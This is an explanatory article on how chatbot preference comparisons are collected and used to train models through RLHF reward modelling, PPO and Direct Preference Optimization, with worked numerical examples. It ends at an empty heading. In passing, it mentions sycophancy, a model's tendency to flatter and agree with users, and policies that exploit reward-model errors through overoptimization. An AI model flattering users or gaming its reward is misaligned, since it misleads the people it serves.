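# Pairwise preference comparisons from chatbot users, and their use in RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization

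## What is recorded when a person picks one of two chatbot responses

A pairwise comparison is a record of a prompt, two chatbot responses to it, and which response a person preferred. Chatbot developers collect large numbers of these comparisons and use them to train their language models to produce the kind of response people pick. The best-known training methods that use them are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The person choosing may be a user of the product, a volunteer on a public website, or someone a company pays to compare responses, although people often call all these records "user preferences".

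### Why one prompt gives two different responses

A language model is a computer system that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the words "So long and thanks for" as an example. Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software draws one word at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw was "all", the next probabilities are 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your". (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

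If the software runs twice from the same starting point, it may pick "all" the first time and "the" the second, and the two texts then differ from there on. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives this as the reason one question can get different answers. "Instead of turning left, she turned" can sensibly continue with "right", "around" or "back", and the choice is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token instead of the most probable one.

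The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For "all the" in the example it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. These products shrink fast: if each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the response as a whole has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

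$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it, and |*y*| is the number of tokens. For "all the", with natural logarithms, the sum is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. No term can be above zero, so a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality.

The symbol π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing actions. In chatbot training, the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training a policy on comparisons changes these probabilities so that sampling from the model more often produces the sort of response people prefer.

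### What the model has learned before anyone compares

Comparisons come late in training, after pre-training, in which developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After every prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the correct token more probable. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but often continues a request instead of answering it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced the output "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

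In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, developers assemble instructions with a suitable response to each, and train the model to predict the tokens of the response, given the instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. It then trained on comparisons, using about 33,000 prompts. The order matters because a person can hardly make a useful choice between two outputs that both ignore the question.

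Two limits of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) make comparisons attractive. SFT requires someone to produce a good response for the model to imitate, and Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. SFT also provides only examples to follow, while a comparison adds an example of what to avoid. Jurafsky and Martin single this out as the new kind of feedback in preference training.

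### One comparison, from the screen to the file

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "My sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. Have I killed it?" Instead of the usual single response, two appear side by side. The left one says the starter is probably just hungry and will recover with regular feeding. The right one explains that a starter is a culture of yeast and bacteria, that many things affect its smell, and that the user could always begin a new one. Above them is a question, which in ChatGPT has read "Which response do you prefer?", according to a user's forum post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*. The user clicks the left response.

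The two responses may be random draws from a single model, or they may come from two models or two versions of one model. In the latter case, the person's choice is also a small piece of evidence about which model is better. In either case, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write the outcome as four items: the prompt *x*, the responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, and a label *z*, which is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. When both responses come from the same model, neither position has an advantage on average, so *z* should be 1 about half the time over many prompts, and the information to learn from is in the texts of the responses.

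A company's own log of the event holds more than four items. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, a site where people can try the company's models, lists the contents: the conversation so far, any files the user uploaded, both responses, the vote, which model generated each response, and the settings in force. Most of this never reaches the training step. What a developer needs for training is a triple, which for the sourdough question would look like this:

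| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| prompt | My sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. Have I killed it? |
| chosen | Probably not. That smell usually means the starter is hungry. Feed it twice a day for a few days and it should recover. |
| rejected | A starter is a culture of yeast and bacteria, and many things can affect its smell. If you are worried, you could begin a new one. |

The response that the person preferred is called the chosen response and the other is called the rejected response, even if the person thought both were fine. TRL, a widely used training library, uses "chosen" and "rejected" as field names. In TRL's documentation, Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen completion "blue" and the rejected completion "green". TRL accepts such a dataset both for DPO and for training a reward model, a separate network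 that scores responses. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is now winding down, calls the same three fields the input, the preferred output and the non-preferred output.

Most chats have more than one turn, so everything before the compared responses is recorded as the prompt. If the user replies "It has been in the fridge for a month" and again gets two responses, the new record's prompt consists of the first question, the response about feeding, and the new message. Lambert writes that the conversation normally continues from the chosen response. A long chat with a choice at every turn can supply many training records.

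LMArena (2025), the company behind a public comparison site, draws two new models after each vote and gives both models the winning response as their history. If the user votes for neither side, each new model gets the history of its own side. A model may therefore have to continue a conversation that another model began, which can affect how well it does. In LMArena's data from April to July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in later rounds when the previous winning response had also come from a Gemini model. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session, though one session had 118 votes.

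### What the record leaves out

The triple records only which response the person preferred, not how strongly or why. It would be the same whether the sourdough user found the left response far more useful or hardly cared which one they picked. The user may have chosen that response because they knew its advice was right, because it was shorter, or because it opened with reassurance. A training method that uses only this record cannot distinguish between these reasons. It can only use what chosen responses have in common over thousands of records.

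A response recorded as "chosen" is not necessarily good. Jurafsky and Martin print an example from a public dataset of comparisons by paid workers, in which the prompt is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, since tomatoes are fruits. The rejected response is "Yes." The chosen one first admits ignorance, then falsely says that all processed foods in bottles are "smoothies" in the United States. Jurafsky and Martin add that many chosen responses in such datasets are not very good, but that training on them still seems to help as long as the chosen response is the better of the two. Because each record only compares two responses, no number of them can show by itself whether the model's answers have become good or only less bad.

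*Stupid Feature*, another post on OpenAI's forum, complains about two answers that differed only in a capital letter, and about having to pick one when both were wrong. If the user picked one anyway, the record would look the same as a considered choice. Converting the responses to chosen and rejected also discards which one was on the left, so the triple would not show a habit of clicking the left one. There is some evidence on how often users choose carelessly.

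### Ties, grades and edits

Designers of comparison screens have added buttons to recover some of this information. The simplest addition is a tie button. LMArena's public dataset has four possible outcomes for a vote: the first model, the second model, a tie, or "both bad". A voter who chooses "both bad" is judging the responses themselves, not their order. An annotation tool from NVIDIA combines most of the common options on one screen. The annotator can prefer either response, strongly prefer either, call a tie, mark both as bad, or skip the pair.

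Paid annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale, which runs from a strong preference for one response through a tie to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early research. A scale with an even number of points has no middle, so the annotator has to favor one response. Some developers also have annotators improve the chosen response by hand. The edited version ranks above the chosen response, which ranks above the rejected one, so a developer can form three pairs from the three texts.

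Developers discard much of this extra information before training. Lambert notes that in Anthropic's early work, the researchers reduced the eight grades to a binary label when they trained a reward model. A tie or a "both bad" vote has no chosen response, so it doesn't fit in a plain triple, and a developer has to leave it out or use a method that allows for ties. Developers can still use grades to filter the data, for instance by keeping only the pairs where the preference was clear.

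### Who does the comparing

Three groups of people produce these records, and they differ in whose question the responses answer.

Comparisons in a product such as ChatGPT interrupt users who are asking about something they need. These users know better than anyone what they wanted, which is Cai and Li's main argument for using their choices, but they note the drawback that users don't have to choose carefully. Some users decline to choose, including one who wrote in a post on opting out that they delete the chat whenever the question appears. According to Lambert, some companies train future models on these choices, while others use them only to compare models.

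Volunteers compare chatbots on Arena, a public site formerly called LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals which models they were. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that their votes feed public leaderboards and that the company shares some of the feedback with model developers. Visitors write their own prompts, as ordinary users do, but people who come to test chatbots may well ask different things from people who want help with a problem. The 2025 dataset holds about 140,000 conversations in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English.

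Paid annotators compare responses as a job, under written instructions, and often judge responses to prompts they didn't write. For InstructGPT, most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, while contractors whom OpenAI had picked with a screening test decided which response was better. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model learned the preferences of a small group, chiefly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than human values in general. The person who writes a prompt may not always be the best judge of the responses. Lambert reports that John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, asked whether separating the two roles would reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

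Developers still get most of their preference data from paid workers. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and he gives a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as an example of a smaller order. He also writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human comparisons along with its methods for collecting them. So when a company reports that it trained a model on "human preferences", those preferences most likely came from people it paid, and the phrase alone is not evidence of what the product's users chose.

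A developer can use these records to train a model with either RLHF or DPO. In RLHF, the developer first fits a reward model to the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In DPO, the developer directly adjusts the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

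## How RLHF turns choices into a reward

RLHF requires a numerical score for every response the policy might write, but a comparison records only which of two responses a person preferred. Early researchers asked for comparisons anyway because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to give consistent ratings. To get scores from comparisons, developers assume that each response has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. They then look for the scores that best fit the recorded choices.

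### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it for tournaments in the 1920s. Chess ratings rest on a version of it. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

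$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reassuring answer about the sourdough starter has a score of 2.0 and the other answer has a score of 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so people should choose the reassuring answer about 75% of the time, which is odds of about three to one. The difference in scores is always the natural logarithm of the odds, and the natural logarithm of three is about 1.1.

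Adding 10 to both scores, 2.0 and 0.9, gives 12.0 and 10.9, which still differ by 1.1, so the prediction stays at 75%. The scores therefore show only how responses to the same prompt compare, not whether any of them is good. Doubling both scores does change the prediction, because 4.0 and 1.8 differ by 2.2, which corresponds to 90%.

A single comparison doesn't record how strongly the person preferred the chosen response. The Bradley–Terry model estimates that strength from how often people agree. If 75 of 100 people choose the first response, the gap between the two responses' rewards is about 1.1, and if they split evenly, the gap is zero. Most pairs in a real dataset have only one choice, so developers need a model that can combine evidence from many similar pairs.

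### Training the reward model

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In a language model, the last layer converts the internal representation of a text into a score for every possible next token. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer from the SFT model and trained the network to output one number for a prompt and response together. The reward model therefore starts with what the SFT model learned about language. They used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion, because this saved computation and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

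For a comparison with chosen response *y*_c and rejected response *y*_r, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the sourdough example, if the person chose the response with the higher score, the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.288. If they chose the other one, it is −log 0.25, or 1.386. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, and a choice changes the model more when the model gave it a lower probability. The strength of each adjustment to the gap is one minus that probability, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

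The loss also discourages overconfidence. If 75 of 100 people choose the first response, a gap of 1.1 gives an average loss of 0.562. A gap of zero, which treats the choice as a coin toss, gives 0.693, and a gap of 3 is even worse, at 0.799.

To collect data faster, Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt instead of comparing two at a time. They then split each ranking into all its pairs, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36. When they shuffled these pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, since each response appeared in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also meant the network had to score each response only once. The loss for each prompt is divided by its number of pairs because otherwise, as Lambert explains,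 prompts with more responses would dominate training. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflected more than the habits of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the new annotators' choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. Annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a new annotator's choices almost as well as another annotator's choices would. All the annotators were paid and worked under the same instructions, and ordinary users might differ more from each other.

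### Training the policy against the reward

Once there is a reward model, the next stage needs prompts but no human judgments. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 customer prompts for it. They trained the policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

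The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

The reward for each response is, in effect, its score minus β times this log-ratio. If the policy has become about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to write the response that scores 2.0, the log-ratio is 10. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 and the reward is 1.5. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 2.0 and the reward is zero, so the 0.9 response would have a higher reward, provided that its probability had not changed.

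Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization of the reward model. Most of the responses their annotators ranked came from SFT models, so the reward model had learned to judge that kind of text, and its scores for very different text were extrapolations. Without a penalty, training would favor any high-scoring text, including text scored highly by mistake. A developer can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model on them, as Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent.

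Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the best policy, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The sizes of the gaps between scores therefore matter as well as their order. The objective has an exact solution, which DPO starts from.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, to train the policy. In outline, one step goes as follows:

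1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response, and the software compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's to work out the penalty at each token.
3. A fourth network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the response. The difference between the reward obtained and this estimate is the advantage.
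4. The software makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO limits the change: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, the objective gives no credit for moving it further in the same direction.

The policy then writes new responses and the process repeats. In its plain form, the procedure needs four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward and value models had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. Training updates the policy and the value model, so the software must also store the quantities needed for those updates.

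PPO made the models worse at some standard language tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. The developers reduced this decline by mixing in ordinary next-token training on pre-training text. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size in about 73% of comparisons. Training with a reward based on one score per response thus clearly improved the model, as judged by annotators like those who supplied the choices.

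### Preferences that go in a circle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that people prefer A to C equal the odds that they prefer A to B multiplied by the odds that they prefer B to C. If both of those are three to one, the odds for A over C are nine to one, so people would prefer A 90% of the time. The model can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because C's score would have to be both below B's and above A's, when A's is already above B's.

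A person can follow a consistent rule and still choose in a circle. Suppose someone judges three answers to the sourdough question on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of them. The answers rank as follows, with 1 as the best:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A person might prefer response A to B because A is more accurate and shorter, B to C because B is more accurate and warmer, and C to A because C is shorter and warmer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that such cycles in human preferences occur because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

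Votes on Arena, the public comparison site, contain cycles between models. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined preference matrices, tables of how often each model beats each other model. On tasks with images as input, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. An older set of text votes had another cycle, among three early open models. A newer matrix of five text models had no cycle but still did not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single score. Llama 4 Maverick beat DeepSeek R1, which beat DeepSeek V3. With single scores, Maverick's lead over V3 would have to be larger than both of the other leads, but it was smaller than one of them.

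Some of the margins are tiny. In a cycle among image generators, the winners of the three pairings took 52%, 52% and 51% of the votes, and Gharat and colleagues don't test whether chance could have produced these margins.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, ran such a test on Arena votes. The test relies on the fact that scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In 15,001 votes between 32 models, excluding ties, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds could not be explained by any set of scores. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise alone produced an average of 2.5%, and a share as high as 4.2% was rare (*p* = 0.008).

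The violation is therefore probably real, but small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that using single scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, whereas the outcome of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Xing also warns that combining votes from different people and prompts can itself create cycles, so a cycle in Arena's totals doesn't show that any one voter has circular preferences.

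### How well single scores predict votes

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis of Arena, supports the Bradley–Terry model for most pairs. It used 1.8 million votes on 129 models to compare the log-odds in direct contests between two models with the log-odds implied by each model's results against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of the implied log-odds, almost exactly the one-for-one relation expected if each model has a single score.

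The prediction was worse for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. When two versions of one model were compared, the log-odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times what single scores predicted, so a predicted win rate of 70% would actually be about 76%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their features, so people compare them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard, with no model moving more than three places.

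*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the general preference model, a proposed replacement for the Bradley–Terry model. It scores each pair of responses instead of each response, and swapping the two reverses the score's sign, so it can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bakshi and colleagues tested a model of this kind and other flexible models on Arena votes held out from training. Compared with Bradley–Terry, the flexible models reduced prediction loss by at most about 0.02%, and they did worse on pairs of chatbots that were not in the training data. The cycles in Arena's votes seem too slight for these models to improve predictions much.

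These results don't transfer directly to reward models. An Arena score measures a model's average performance over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Reward models also often train on pairs of responses from the same policy, which are in a sense near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on an older dataset of human preferences between summaries and found that choices between responses from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as expected. The effect did not appear in the training part of the dataset alone, and they consider the question unresolved.

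### When people want different things

A score can predict votes well and still be a poor guide to what a chatbot should do. Xing gives a constructed example with three responses, where A is the best and C the worst. People easily notice what is wrong with C when they see it beside B, but attend less closely to the other differences. The log-odds in the example correspond to these rates, where each row shows how often people choose that response:

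| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 88% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 12% | – | 26% |

Most people prefer A to each alternative, but the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put B first. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the choices alone can't show whether a near-even split means that two responses are equally good or that the difference between them is hard to see.

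B comes first because it has the highest average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, produces the same order.

The main step of the argument is short. At the scores that minimize the loss, each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins:

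$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r_a - r_b\big) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of winning against each opponent, so its total on the left is larger. Its total on the right must then be larger too, which means it has a higher average win rate.

The Borda order matters most when the choices come from people who want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not in the reward model's input, including who made it. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention it less, even though the low-income students who need the information lose far more than the others gain.

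Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes, and that the information benefits a low-income student by 10 units and harms a high-income student by 1 unit. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so a chatbot that maximized the average benefit would include it. But 80% of the choices favor leaving it out, and the Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39, in favor of the answer without it. The gap would be the same if the information benefited a low-income student by 1,000 units, because it reflects the size of the two groups and not how much is at stake for each.

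Pooling doesn't always cause this problem. If the differences between people are random and follow the same distribution for every response, the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as average benefit. In the Pell Grant case they don't, because one group gains far more from that particular information. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Accurate numerical ratings would make this possible, at least in theory. The researchers warn, however, that following the average gives great weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

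The comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce an enormous number of responses and the model changes as its developers collect data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions this mismatch but maintains that every training objective of this kind amounts to a rule for making collective decisions. No real dataset compares all possible responses equally often, so the Borda result describes an idealized version of RLHF.

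### Alternatives to one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to output a probability distribution over possible scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the data affects people's choices. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness choices, and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness choices. When the researchers mixed the two kinds without labels, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected the mixture.

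*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that separate pairwise choices can't identify types of annotator with different preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. InstructGPT's annotators produced such rankings, but the reward model's loss treats each ranking as a set of separate pairs.

Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. That policy may mix several responses instead of always giving a single best one. For example, if people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin, the policy gives each response a third of the time.

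Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, study the same idea as a way to choose between finished models. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for picking a model at random, such that no rival is expected to win more than half its contests against the pick. It allows for cycles, but can change abruptly when the votes shift slightly. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, while Spanish-speaking users' preferences form a cycle. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, the lottery always picks model 1. At 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 equally often, and model 2 about 1% of the time.

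They therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the win rate in the group where it does worst. When they grouped Arena votes by the language of the prompt, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery split its picks among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and had a substantially higher win rate in its worst language group.

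## How DPO trains on comparisons without a separate reward model

The RLHF objective rewards high-scoring responses and penalizes distance from the reference model. InstructGPT's developers needed a reinforcement learning algorithm and four networks to maximize it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the objective's exact solution to train the policy directly on comparisons, with the same kind of loss that developers use to train a reward model. They started with the formula for the best policy under a given reward, solved it for the reward under which a given policy is best, and put that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula.

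### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, RLHF maximizes the average of the reward minus β times the log-ratio, over responses sampled from the policy. Let ℓ_π(*y*) stand for the log-ratio, log π(*y*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*). Since *r* equals β log *e*^(*r*/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

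The denominator on the right is a weight for each response: its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The weights don't usually add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each weight by their total, *Z*(*x*), turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

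The denominator in the first equation is therefore *Z*(*x*) times π\*, and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals π\*.

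Suppose only three responses are possible and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | New probability | Log-ratio, new to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5*e* = 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3*e*² = 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The weights add up to 3.776, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. With these probabilities, the objective equals log 3.776, or 1.329. Keeping the reference model unchanged would give 1.1. Always answering with B would earn the highest reward, 2, but subtracting the penalty of 1.204 would leave 0.796.

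β sets how far the probabilities move. At β = 10 they barely change, to 0.494, 0.327 and 0.179. At β = 0.1, B's probability is above 99.99%.

### From the policy back to the reward

The formula for π\* is of little direct use for a language model, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already 2.5 billion responses of two tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing the sum. They take the logarithm of both sides of the formula and solve for the reward:

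$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

For response B in the table, this gives 0.671 + 1.329 = 2, which is B's reward. The unknown *Z*(*x*) is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting one reward from another cancels it. B's log-ratio minus A's is 0.671 − (−0.329) = 1, which equals the difference between their rewards, and A's minus C's is also 1.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only such differences. Under that model, the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

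$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_1)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_2)\big)$$

This equation contains only probabilities from two language models, with no reward or *Z*(*x*). The log-ratio multiplied by β, written βℓ_π(*y*), takes the place of the score, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward.

The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training. For a comparison with chosen response *y*_c and rejected response *y*_r, the DPO loss is

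$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_c)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_r)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of the scores. The expression in the outer brackets is the margin. Computing it requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model.

### One training pair

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen sourdough answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −44, and β is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Every pair starts with this loss, even this one, where the model is much more likely to write the rejected answer.

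Some training later, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 4 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 10. The margin is now 0.1 × (4 + 10) = 1.4. The policy's implicit rewards give the recorded choice a probability of σ(1.4), about 80%, and the loss is 0.220. The table compares this with other possible changes:

| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss | Weight of the next adjustment |
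|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +4 | −10 | 1.4 | 0.220 | 0.20 |
| −5 | −19 | 1.4 | 0.220 | 0.20 |
| −10 | +4 | −1.4 | 1.620 | 0.80 |

In the third row, both answers have become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 150. The loss is still the same as in the second row because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. The probability taken from the two answers must have gone to other responses, which the person never saw. Controlled experiments have found that chosen responses often become less likely during DPO, and Meta added a term to the loss for Llama 3 partly to prevent this.

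A low loss also doesn't mean that the policy is more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. In the second row, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −56 and the rejected answer has −54, so the rejected answer is still about seven times as likely. The loss can still be low because DPO measures each response against the reference model, which gave the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one.

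The last column comes from the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters θ to change the loss. With r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)\nabla_\theta\Big[\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it increases the difference in square brackets. It raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with equal weight on each. If both responses begin with the same words, the effects on those words cancel exactly.

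The factor that begins with σ is the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit rewards. It is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.2 once the margin is 1.4, and would be 0.8 if the margin were −1.4. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore have less influence as their margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

The loss pushes equally hard on both log-probabilities, but they need not change by the same amount. Both depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers the rejected response's log-probability can also lower the chosen response's. A step meant to raise the chosen response can therefore produce the result in the third row of the table.

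### What DPO removes and what it keeps

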